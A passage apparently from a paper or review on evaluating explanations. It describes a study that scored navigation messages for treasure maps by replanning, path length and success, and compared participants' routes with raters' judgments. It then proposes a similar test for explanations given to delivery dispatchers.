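*U* = −α × replanning − β × path length + γ × success rate

Replanning counts how often the player had to go back to the message for new instructions, and path length is the length of the shortest successful route. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each part. For each map, the researchers used this score to pick a good, a medium and a bad message.

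In a test of the messages, 50 participants searched without one and 150 searched with one. A message shortened the route by about 8 steps on average, and each improvement in grade, from bad to medium or from medium to good, shortened it by nearly 4 more. The benefit varied from map to map. Another 50 people rated the messages, and their ratings followed the same order.

Ratings therefore agreed with performance here, unlike in the pension and chess studies. One likely reason is that the raters could see the whole map and check whether a message would work, while novices choosing a pension age had no way to check. The raters also compared all three messages for each map, whereas people in the pension study saw only one kind of explanation.

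The writers adjusted their messages to what could go wrong. They wrote longer messages for maps with more corridors and dead ends than for open maps, where a wrong turn is easy to correct. The distance to the treasure made little difference to a message's length.

Messages that included directions led to routes of 25 steps, compared with 34 for messages that described only where the treasure was. But the simulated player often failed to follow long lists such as "go up 3, then right 2, then down 4", because one mistake spoiled every later step. On difficult maps, people gave higher ratings to messages that combined directions with a landmark or the location of the goal. Directions differ from the steps in a search trace because the listener has to carry them out, while a dispatcher never has to compute a relaxed plan.

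These messages explained how to do something, while a dispatcher asks why the planner did something. The same kind of test would still work: after each explanation, researchers could have dispatchers plan deliveries for a new set of vans and roads, and compare the cost of those deliveries with the cost of deliveries planned by dispatchers who received no explanation or an empty one.
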